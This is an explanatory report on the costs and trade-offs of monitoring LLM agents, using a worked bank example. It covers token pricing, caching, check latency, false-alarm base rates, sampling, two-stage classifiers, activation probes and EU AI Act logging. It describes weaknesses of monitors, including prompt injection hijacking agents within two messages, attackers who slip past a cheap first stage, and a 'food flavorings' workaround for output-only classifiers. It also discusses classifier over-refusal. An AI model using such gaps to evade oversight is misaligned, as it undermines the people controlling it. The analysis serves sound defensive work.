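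The bank can reduce this risk by first running the enforcement system without the power to act and recording what it would have done. With the outdated vendor list, staff would have seen that the system would order a quarantine within a minute, and that every violation it flagged was a legitimate upload. They would need to repeat the trial whenever the model, a tool or a rule changed, and the provider may not tell them when the model changes.

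## What does continuous monitoring cost?

At late-2026 list prices, having a model read its agent's records could cost the bank from $60 to $74,400 a day, depending on which model it uses and how often that model reads. This is one of six main costs of monitoring, and the bank doesn't pay all of them.

| Cost | What makes it grow | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The number of events captured | Whoever runs the machine: the bank for its harness, the vendor and the model provider for their own servers |
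| Storage | The size of the records and how long they are kept | Each company, for its own copies |
| Rule checks | The number of actions, plus the staff time to write and update the rules | The bank |
| Model-based checks | The tokens the monitoring model reads and writes | The bank for checks it orders, the provider for its own safety classifiers |
| Waiting | The time taken by checks that must finish before an action | Applicants, and the bank if they give up |
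| Human review | The number of alerts and the minutes each one takes | The bank |

The provider presumably recovers the cost of its classifiers through its prices. Rao and colleagues add some non-computing costs, such as hiring and training people who can oversee the monitoring. They also cite researchers who predict that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep agents easy to monitor, and who call this a "monitorability tax".

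### Recording and storage

Capturing events takes processor time on the machine that runs the agent, but usually not much. AgentSight slowed its agents by about 3%. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane, the kernel control built by Zheng and colleagues, slowed a replay of an agent's recorded actions by 1.9% and compiling the Linux kernel by 6.5%. Compiling starts many short programs, and ActPlane delays starting a program more than any other operation. No rule was broken during these tests, so the figures don't include the time taken to deal with a violation.

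Storing text is also cheap if the bank saves each message only once. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates a 10-kilobyte web page with about 2,500 tokens, or four bytes a token. At that rate, the bank's 600 million new tokens a day take up 2.4 gigabytes, or about 880 gigabytes a year. But if every application included a two-megabyte passport photograph, the photographs would add 20 gigabytes a day.

A careless logging setup could store far more text than this. Each request to the model repeats the earlier conversation, so a harness that saves every request in full will save the first step of a run 30 times. That would produce about 37 gigabytes of text a day. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives $0.10 per gigabyte per day for files that its models can search. At that price, keeping a year of text would cost about $80 a day if the text were saved once, and about $1,260 a day if every request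 were saved in full. An archive that nobody needs to search quickly would cost much less.

### How many tokens the monitor reads

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor partly by its view (how much of the record it reads) and its cadence (how often it reads). Together these determine most of the cost of a model-based check.

Suppose the bank has a model check the agent after every step and shows it everything the agent has done so far. The model reads 2,000 tokens after the first step, 4,000 after the second and 60,000 after the last:

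2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 2,000 × (30 × 31) ÷ 2 = 930,000

If the monitoring model rereads the whole transcript after every step, a run of *n* steps with *t* tokens each requires it to read *t* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens in total, which grows roughly with the square of *n*. Doubling the length of the run doubles the number of checks and nearly doubles the average amount the model reads at each one. At 2,000 tokens per step, a 30-step run requires 930,000 tokens and a 60-step run requires 3.66 million, almost four times as many.

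If the model reads only the last five steps each time, the first four checks are shorter and the other 26 cover 10,000 tokens each:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + 26 × 10,000 = 280,000

This total grows almost in proportion to the run's length. So does the number of tokens needed to read the record once at the end, which is 60,000 for a 30-step run.

The next table multiplies these totals by 10,000 runs a day and shows the cost at three prices. A million input tokens cost $0.10 with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, $2 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and $8 with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

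| What the model reads | Tokens per run | Tokens per day | Daily cost at $0.10 | Daily cost at $2 | Daily cost at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, after every step | 930,000 | 9.3 billion | $930 | $18,600 | $74,400 |
| Last five steps, after every step | 280,000 | 2.8 billion | $280 | $5,600 | $22,400 |
| Whole record, once at the end | 60,000 | 600 million | $60 | $1,200 | $4,800 |

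The cost varies 80-fold with the choice of model and about 15-fold with the reading pattern. The setup in the cheapest row also leaves no chance of stopping the agent. In the prompt injection attacks that Pramod and colleagues collected, where planted text takes over an agent, the median span from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completed harm was only two messages.

Longer runs can cost more than the formula predicts, because Haiku 5.5's price rises to $0.50 per million tokens for any request over 100,000 tokens. The bank's runs stay below this limit, but a 60-step run would pass it after step 50. Rereading that run in full would cost 81 cents, almost nine times the 9.3 cents for a 30-step run.

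The agent's own bill grows in the same way. According to *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025), input made up 99% of the tokens that Claude 4 Sonnet processed on OpenRouter in September 2025. A monitor that used the same model as the bank's agent and reread everything would therefore roughly double the bank's input bill.

Monitors in research papers don't always fit these three patterns. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) reports a monitor that used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, plus 2,300 to 3,400 for setting up each run. Over 30 steps, it would use about 110,000 to 144,000 tokens, well below the 280,000 needed to read the last five steps each time. But the paper's agents did different work, so their steps may have contained less text than the bank's.

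Other designs need more model calls. Pramod and colleagues averaged several scores from the monitor at each check, and each extra score required another call. One of their monitors made two calls for each message from the agent, one to pick out relevant passages and one to score them.

The monitor's output costs money too. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard that gives its decision and a reason in an average of 78 tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, the price for both Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, 300,000 verdicts of that length a day would cost $234. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the bank would pay another $3,000 a day.

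### The discount for repeated input

Most of the 930,000 tokens are text that the monitor has already read, and providers charge less for repeated text. With prompt caching, the provider keeps a processed copy of a prompt for a limited time and reuses it when a later request starts with the same text. For GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store new text for 30 minutes and $0.10 per million to reuse it.

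In the bank's case, each of the 60,000 tokens is new once. The other 870,000 are repeats:

- New text: 60,000 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.150
- Repeated text: 870,000 × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.087

Monitoring a run costs about 24 cents instead of $1.86, and the daily bill falls from $18,600 to $2,370. Anthropic charges the same token prices for Sonnet 5.5, but its cheapest cache lasts five minutes, slightly less time than one of the bank's runs takes.

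With caching, rereading the whole record also becomes cheaper than reading only the last five steps. It would cost less than half as much and let the monitor see more. A cache matches a prompt from its beginning, and once the run is past step five, a view of the last five steps starts at a different place each time. Almost none of that text qualifies for the discount, so the bank would still pay about $5,600 a day to read it.

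The bank could easily lose the discount, for example if its engineers put the current time at the top of the monitor's instructions. Every request would then start differently, so nothing would match the stored text and the bank would pay the storage price for all 930,000 tokens. Its daily bill would be $23,250, more than without caching. A long pause has a smaller effect. If a run stops at step 20 for more than 30 minutes while a clerk looks at something, storing the 40,000 tokens again costs 10 cents.

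Even with a perfect cache, the cost of rereading grows faster than the length of the run. A 60-step run would cost about 65 cents, 2.8 times as much as a 30-step run.

### How long the checks take

Three kinds of check are common. A rule engine compares an action with written conditions, such as a list of approved addresses. A guard model is usually a small model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. A model-based judge is a general-purpose model that receives the record and a question about it.

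*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed all three kinds of monitor on the same tasks, using agents that control simulated robots. A system based purely on rules added almost no time to a task. Guard models that made one call per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and designs that made several model calls added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds. Two of the slow systems are classified as rule-based, but they call a language model to interpret their rules or to reason about each action. A buyer can therefore learn little about a product's speed from the label "rule-based".

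Most other measurements come from papers that test their own systems under their own conditions. The papers on rule engines include *AgentWall* (2026), *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) and *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026). *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) and *Persona Guardrail* (2026) test guard models. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) and *MCAIR* (2026) timed model-based judges, and *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates written rules into a form a program can check.

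| Kind of check | Source | Time added | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* | From about 1.4 microseconds | One event, without model or network time |
| Rules | *AgentWall* | 0.198 milliseconds on average | One decision, in a very small set of tests |
| Rules | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 0.19 milliseconds at the server, 0.72 at the agent (medians) | One decision, with 32 agents running at once |
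| Guard model | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* | About 8 to 15 milliseconds for its own models, over 57 for Llama Guard 3 | One input on an H100, a powerful chip |
| Guard model | *Persona Guardrail* | Under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls (target) | One call of up to 4,096 tokens, without network or application time |
| Guard model | *SAFETY SENTRY* | 0.15 seconds for Llama Guard 3-8B, 1.57 for its own model | One agent step on an A40, an older chip |
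| Model-based judge | *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 seconds on average | One call to a model on local machines |
| Model-based judge | *MCAIR* | 2.13 seconds for GPT-4o-mini, 3.11 for DeepSeek-V3.2 | One whole run of about 5,000 tokens, through a provider's interface |
| Rules translated by a model | *VIGIL* | 4.38 seconds, including 0.27 for the check itself | One whole run |

The table's broad order is believable because it matches the robot study, but the table can't be used to rank individual products. Llama Guard 3 appears in two rows with very different times, measured on different chips and with different inputs. In the *Formal Policy Enforcement* tests, the same kind of decision took almost four times as long when timed from the agent as when timed at the server. The 4,096-token limit in *Persona Guardrail* would cover about two of the bank's 30 steps.

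The *SAFETY SENTRY* measurements are the easiest to apply to the bank because they cover single steps and include the agent's time, 3.75 seconds per step. If the guard took 1.57 seconds on each of the bank's steps, it would add 47 seconds, or 13%, to a six-minute run. Across 10,000 applications a day, that is about 131 hours of extra waiting. Llama Guard 3-8B would add 4.5 seconds to each run, and a rule engine that took 0.72 milliseconds per decision would add about 0.02 seconds.

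*SARC* (2026), which proposes a design for governing agents, recommends against any check that needs another model call before an action. It argues that such a check doubles the delay at each step, and that the checking model can give different answers to the same question, which is the kind of inconsistency the check was supposed to control.

The measurements don't support the first argument as a general rule, since the guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* added 42% to the agent's time and Llama Guard added 4%. The delay would double only if the checking model were as slow as the agent's. The second argument is stronger, and the bank should use rules wherever it can write them. But a list of approved values can't be used to tell whether a sentence on an employer's website is an instruction aimed at the agent. For these cases, *SARC* suggests converting the judgement into a fixed classifier or rule in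 advance. The classifier would give the same answer to the same input each time, but that answer could be wrong.

A check can also run while the agent is working, which uses computing power but adds no delay. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which deals with encrypted requests, guard models finished before the main model had written its 200-token answer. Applicants would have waited no longer, but the guards needed a second graphics processor, and Llama Guard took up about 140 gigabytes of its memory when run separately. The bank could check the credit bureau's reply this way while the model works on its next step. It couldn't do this with the tool call that follows, because the check can't start until the model has written the call.

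Monitoring occasionally saves time. *MCAIR* reports that correcting an agent mid-run cut one model's average running time by 27% and its token use by 33%, because the corrections often made the agent stop sooner. The paper tested this on runs chosen for their failures, so the saving would be much smaller at a bank where most runs go well. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, which the bank doesn't have.

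### How many alerts staff have to review

Suppose one of the bank's 10,000 daily runs goes badly wrong. The monitor detects 90% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. On an average day it produces:

- Real alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, although the monitor is right about 99% of all runs. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because good runs are so much more common. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

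*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*, which the bank probably doesn't know.

| Bad runs | Real alerts per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

If one run in 10,000 is bad, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009% for half of its alerts to be real. Few published tests include enough harmless runs to measure a rate that low. Pramod and colleagues report detection at a false alarm rate of up to 10%. A 10% rate would give the bank about 1,000 false alarms a day.

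The cost of review depends on how closely staff read each flagged record. At five minutes an alert, 101 alerts a day take about eight and a half hours, slightly more than one person's working day. A complete record contains about 45,000 words and takes three hours to read, so reading every flagged record in full would take 303 hours a day, or the work of 38 people. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs the bank $60, a figure invented for this example, the quick review costs about $505 a day and the full one about $18,200. The full review would cost nearly as much as having a $2 model reread everything without caching.

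Alerts also arrive at night. If the bank wants somebody to respond within minutes at any hour, it has to staff all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least five people working 40 hours each. That would cost $1,440 a day even if no alerts came. The reviewer on duty would get an alert about every 14 minutes. If bad runs occur independently, about four days in ten would pass without a real alert.

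The bank also needs to know whether a monitor's advertised false alarm rate is per run or per step, because a small error rate per step adds up over a run, as it did with GAAT. To keep false alarms to 1% of runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 3,000.

A cheaper monitor can leave more work for the reviewer. Llama Guard 3-8B answers in about three tokens, enough for "safe" or "unsafe" but not for a reason. *SAFETY SENTRY* points out that the reviewer then has to examine the full record. The paper's own guard is slower, but it gives an explanation and, when it refers the decision to a person, a question for them to answer. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each minute saved is worth $1. But if the explanation is wrong, the reviewer may approve a bad run more quickly.

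False alarms were a common complaint long before most companies had agents to monitor. Cisco's *Splunk Report Shows Observability is a Business Catalyst for AI Adoption* (2025) reports that 52% of 1,855 IT and engineering staff surveyed said their teams struggled with a high volume of false alerts. Splunk, which Cisco owns, sells monitoring software.

### What companies report spending

For Splunk's next survey, published on October 20, 2026, Oxford Economics questioned 2,050 IT operations and engineering professionals in ten countries in February and March. According to Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), 57% said their telemetry had cost more than the infrastructure it monitored, and 55% said they couldn't control what they spent on AI. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* adds that half had received a surprise telemetry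 bill during the year.

Unexpected bills can make monitoring worse. ITPro's *Enterprises are being stung by unexpected AI bills* reports that about a third of respondents said surprise costs had led them to reduce data coverage or shorten retention. The article seems to use the survey's UK answers for some figures, since it gives 65% where Cisco gives 57%.

The survey is weak evidence of what it costs to monitor an agent. Respondents gave their own impressions, which nobody checked against invoices. "Observability" includes the monitoring of ordinary servers and websites, and the published results don't separate out agents. Splunk also benefits from the findings, because Cisco's announcement presents observability software as the way to control AI spending. Elastic, which sells competing tools, has a similar interest in its own survey, which found that 67% of organisations regularly had unexpected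 observability costs.

The 57% figure could also mislead a company whose model runs on somebody else's machines. The bank has about 42 runs under way at any moment, and its harness spends much of each run waiting for replies, so a few ordinary servers could handle the work. If they cost $50 a day, even the cheapest model-based check in this example, at $60, would cost more than the infrastructure. The bank would learn more by comparing its monitoring bill with what it pays the model provider for the agent, or with the cost of a wrongly opened account.

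An organisation may have nobody responsible for making that comparison. In the same survey, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. At the bank, the engineers might choose the monitor and pay for its tokens, while the fraud department pays the people who review its alerts. The engineers could then save $234 a day by switching to a guard that gives no reasons, and the fraud department would pay for the extra hours of reading.

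## How can the cost be cut, and what does that lose?

To spend less on model-based checks, the bank could inspect a sample of its runs, use a cheap check to select runs for an expensive one, or concentrate on the most dangerous actions. Each method saves money by examining less, so the choice depends on which faults the bank can tolerate missing.

### Sampling

If the bank inspects a random 1% of its runs, its model reads 100 records a day instead of 10,000, and the bill falls by 99%. Any single bad run then has a 1% chance of landing in the sample. With *n* bad runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

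1 − 0.99ⁿ

This first exceeds 95% when *n* is 299, assuming the model detects every bad run it reads. If it detects only 90% of them, the bank needs an *n* of 332.

| How common the fault is | Bad runs per day | Time until the bank has a 95% chance of sampling one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 1,000 | About 7 hours |
| 1 run in 100 | 100 | 3 days |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 10 | 30 days |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 1 | 299 days |

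In every row, about 300 bad runs happen before the bank can expect to have seen one. That may be acceptable if the agent misspells street names, but not if it opens accounts for fraudsters. A 10% sample would reduce the number of bad runs to 29, but it would cost ten times as much.

Sampling works well for measuring common faults. If the agent mishandles one application in ten, the bank gets about 100 examples from ten days of sampling and can estimate the fault rate to within two percentage points.

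Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies learn from NetFlow, a protocol for recording network traffic. Security teams that use it may log only one packet in 1,000. A thief who copies a large database sends so many packets that some will probably appear in the log. But an agent can do serious harm with one tool call, which a sample could miss, so sampling is better suited to catching an agent stuck in a loop than one that makes a single wrong payment.

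Sampling can catch more failures if it waits until a request has finished. *Gleaner* (2026), a paper on monitoring ordinary web services, criticises "head-based" sampling, which decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace. Because the outcome isn't known yet, this method mostly keeps healthy traces and tends to lose the rare failures. "Tail-based" sampling decides after the request has finished and favours traces with errors or unusual delays. According to *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025), tail-based methods keep more than 80% of abnormal traces and less than 1% of normal ones, while random sampling keeps 1% to 20% of both.

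It is hard to decide which agent traces look abnormal. A tail-based sampler would keep the trace in which the refund service returned an error, but it would probably discard the one in which an agent cancelled a patient's appointment too early, because that trace contained no errors. If someone later asks whether the bank's agent rejects more applicants of one nationality, the bank will also need normal traces for comparison. Since all the new text takes up only 2.4 gigabytes a day, the bank should store everything and sample only what it sends to its model.

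### Two-stage checking

In a two-stage check, a cheap monitor reads every run and an expensive one reads only the runs that the cheap one flags. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two checks and *q* is the share of runs flagged, then:

cost per run = *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

detection rate = *r*₁ × *r*₂

Here *r*₁ is the share of bad runs that the cheap check flags, and *r*₂ is the share of those flagged bad runs that the expensive check confirms.

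Suppose Claude Haiku 5.5 reads each of the bank's records once, at $0.006 a record, and passes 5% of them to a second model that costs $0.48 a record. Suppose also that Haiku flags 95% of bad runs and the second model confirms 90% of those.

- Cost: $0.006 + 0.05 × $0.48 = $0.03 a run, or $300 a day
- Detection: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

Having the expensive model read everything would cost $4,800 a day. The second stage also leaves the bank's staff with fewer false alarms to review. Haiku alone would flag about 500 good runs a day, but if the second model cleared 96% of them, only 20 would reach a person.

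The bank has to measure *r*₂ on flagged runs because the two monitors may miss the same cases. For example, the expensive model might catch 90 of 100 bad runs if it read them all, while the cheap check misses five of the 100. The combination still catches 90 if the expensive model would also have missed those five, but only 85 if it would have caught them all.

The second stage can't catch anything the first one misses, so an attacker who learns to get past the cheap check also avoids the expensive one. The bank could estimate how much the cheap check misses by also sending a random 1% of the unflagged runs to the expensive model, which would cost about $46 a day. But as with any sampling, it would take a long time to reveal a rare kind of miss.

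Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real check of this kind. Before Claude Code runs a command that could do damage, a model gives a single yes-or-no answer on whether to block it. If the answer is yes, the same model reconsiders, reasoning step by step. Both stages use almost the same prompt, so most of the second stage's input is billed at the lower cached price.

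| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the 52 real cases, the first stage detected 93.4% of the dangerous actions (*r*₁) and the two stages together detected 83%, so *r*₂ is about 89%. Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

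A 17% miss rate may still be better than asking people to approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic check blocked 89%. The testers also became less careful, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The experiment is also weak evidence of how well a bank employee would do with five minutes to examine one flagged application.

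The first stage can also be a set of rules, which cost almost nothing to run. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed text patterns classified 74.2% of an agent's steps with enough confidence to skip the model, which cut the cost of model checks by the same share. At the paper's price of $0.0003 a check, the bank would pay about $23 a day for its 300,000 steps instead of $90. When the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps that needed the model rose by less than two percentage points. The saving is therefore predictable, but the bank would still have to find out how often the rules pass a bad step without sending it to the model.

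### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed results for Constitutional Classifiers, a check it runs as a model provider. The classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even when a user tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's safety training. They are trained on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

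*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, in which one classifier read the user's input and another scored Claude's answer as it appeared. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, which made it unusable. An improved version, which was not the one attacked for those 3,000 hours, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of requests refused. It refused more than 95% of a new set of machine-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers.

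In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found ways around the first generation of these classifiers. For example, an attacker could tell Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and a classifier that read only the answer would miss the danger. The team replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, then looked for cheaper ways to run it.

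| Design | Computing, relative to the first design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 (13 found) | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 (2 found) | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small model first | 27.8% | 0.0088 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 (1 found) | 0.050% |

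The cost formula explains the drop between the last two rows. In the third design, the first-stage model cost about a third as much as the second-stage model and passed on about 10% of traffic. Counting the second model's cost as 1, the total was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. In the final design, the first stage was a probe, a tiny classifier whose cost is close to zero. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total was about 0.055. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

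The 3.5% is the new classifiers' computing as a share of the old classifiers' computing, not the model's. The old classifiers added 23.7% to the model's computing, so the new ones should add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from only about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design alongside the new ones, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the drop to 0.05% is about a third.

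The two papers also measured detection differently, so we can't tell from them whether the new system stops more than the 95% reported for the old one. In the newer tests, people made about 198,000 attempts on the final design and found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is a strong result, but the last three rates in the table rest on only two, five and one discoveries, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

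### Monitors that read internal states

The probe is cheap because the model has already done most of its work. As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer uses and the system then discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

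probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer. They calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with four billion weights would need about eight billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many.

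The probe also detects different things than a separate classifier does. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The final system therefore averages the two stages' scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, rather than letting the second stage overrule the first.

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) accept the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and send the cases in between to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a much smaller saving, with costs typically cut by a factor of two to three for the same performance.

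Probes have weaknesses that matter for agents. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and the bank's conversations reach 60,000 tokens. New designs helped with length but did little against attackers who adapt to the probe. *GateWatch* (2026) adds that a probe's decisions are hard to explain and that running many probes at once raises the cost.

A customer of a closed model can't build one of these probes, because the activations never leave the provider's servers. The bank could run an open model on its own machines, have it read the same conversations and probe its activations instead. But the bank would then pay for all that reading, which the provider gets free. It would also be probing a different model, which hadn't seen the agent's hidden reasoning.

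Srikumar and Nguyen present Anthropic's reduction in monitoring overhead, from 23% of the model's computing to about 1%, as an example for companies to follow. Companies can copy the two stages, but most can't copy the probe. Without it, Anthropic's two-stage design used 27.8% as much computing as the original monitoring design, which would be about 6.6% of the model's computing. Some of that saving came from a more efficient second-stage classifier, which alone cut computing to about a third of what the design that read every exchange used. The bank's first stage has to be a set of rules or a small model that it pays for.

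### Matching effort to risk

Srikumar and Nguyen propose that companies decide how closely to monitor an agent by how much harm it could do. They argue that companies currently base this decision on engineering budgets. Under their proposal, companies would keep useful logs without recording every reasoning step, and would concentrate monitoring on high-stakes work. An agent that checks loan applications would be monitored far more closely than one that summarises meetings. Their article is a policy commentary and doesn't test the idea.

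MI9, the monitoring framework developed at Barclays, uses a formula to sort agents this way. Wang, Singhal and colleagues score each agent from 0 to 3 on each of 12 criteria. Four concern autonomy, such as whether the agent needs approval to act, four how much it adapts, and four what it remembers between tasks. The Agency-Risk Index is the total divided by the maximum of 36. Agents at or below 0.25 are in the lowest of four tiers, and agents in higher tiers get more kinds of monitoring, more often.

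Suppose the bank has an agent that summarises meetings. It follows short fixed plans, remembers only the current session and scores 8 out of 36, or 0.22. The bank then gives it a tool for paying suppliers and lets it make payments below a set limit without approval. Its score for decision authority rises from 1 to 2, which brings the total to 9 out of 36, or exactly 0.25. The agent stays in the lowest tier even though it can now send money out of the bank.

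The index misses the change because none of its 12 criteria measures how much harm a tool can do. MI9 has a separate example table that covers financial exposure and whether an action is reversible, but the table is for deciding how firmly to respond to a violation once the bank has noticed it.

MI9 can also recalculate the index while an agent is working. In the paper's example, a customer service agent starts rewriting refund policies, its index rises to 0.71, and MI9 turns on closer monitoring. (The formula can't produce 0.71 from whole-number scores, because 25 points give 0.69 and 26 give 0.72.) Recalculating would help only if the lightest tier of monitoring picked up the change in behaviour. The meeting agent might make a wrong payment the first time it uses the new tool, without having become any more autonomous.

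New tools of this kind seem to be common. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. The bank should therefore recalculate an agent's risk whenever its tools or permissions change, including when an outside operator changes a tool. It could also set a minimum tier for any agent that can move money.

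Assigning risk to the action is more reliable than assigning it to the agent. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a model check, because these actions change nothing or are easy to undo. The classifier checks calls to outside tools by default, so it would check a new payment tool on its first use. A user could still skip this check with a rule that always allows the tool.

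The bank could do the same by having a model read the record only before the bureau query, the passport upload and the account opening. If these came at steps 3, 10 and 30, the model would read 86,000 tokens a run instead of the 930,000 needed to check every step. With a $2 model, the daily bill would fall from $18,600 to $1,720. But if the bank already used prompt caching, the bill would fall by only about a third, from $2,370 to about $1,530, because the model would still have to read every part of the record once. Either way, the bank would lose the chance to notice trouble at the other 27 steps.

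### Is it cheaper to restrict the agent?

Restricting what an agent can do, for example by removing tools or blocking unapproved addresses, may be cheaper than any of these checks because it adds no tokens and no false alarms for staff to review. Taking the payment tool away from the meeting agent would also remove the problem that MI9's index missed.

Srikumar and Nguyen accept that restrictions matter but reply that "constraints alone assume you can predict failures", while monitoring is meant to catch failures nobody predicted.

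This reply is only partly right. To set a restriction, the bank has to foresee a harmful outcome, but not its cause. A block on unapproved addresses stops a leak whether it began with a planted instruction, a software bug or a change of model. Monitors can also depend on foresight. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can list every harmful intention in advance, so the rules a monitor enforces are always incomplete. A classifier trained on weapons questions won't detect a skipped document check. Only a more open-ended review, by a general-purpose model or a person, has much chance of finding a kind of failure nobody foresaw.

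The stronger argument for monitoring is that an agent can do harm with the powers it needs for its job. The bank's agent has to be able to recommend rejecting applicants, so no restriction can stop it from doing so for a bad reason.

Restrictions also take work to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and some tasks need access that breaks the isolation. People who find the limits annoying may remove them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. These problems are bigger for a programmer's agent, whose tasks change daily, than for the bank's, which does one job with three tools. The bank can restrict its agent tightly with little trouble and spend its monitoring budget on the decisions the agent still has to make.

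## Who must keep which records, and do they have the access?

If the bank operates in the European Union and its agent counts as "high-risk", the EU's AI Act will require the bank to keep logs of the agent's work. The Act uses "high-risk" for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The requirement covers only logs the bank controls, which don't include the model's full reasoning or most of what happens at the document vendor.

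The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers that the Act's definitions already cover them. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses, so an agent that rejects applicants because of their income is probably high-risk. The bank might claim an exemption by arguing that each part of the agent does only a narrow procedural task. According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm, the Commission's guidelines allow several AI systems that work together to be assessed as a whole, which would weaken that argument.

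### The bank's two roles

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. The bank built the agent and uses it, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer. The company that runs the model is one of the bank's suppliers.

If the bank had bought a finished agent, the seller would be the system provider. The bank could still become the provider, for example by using a general-purpose agent to assess creditworthiness. The seller would then have to give the bank technical documentation, a list of known failures and access for testing. But according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the seller does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into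 a high-risk system.

### What the log must contain

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people notice when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring by the system provider and the deployer.

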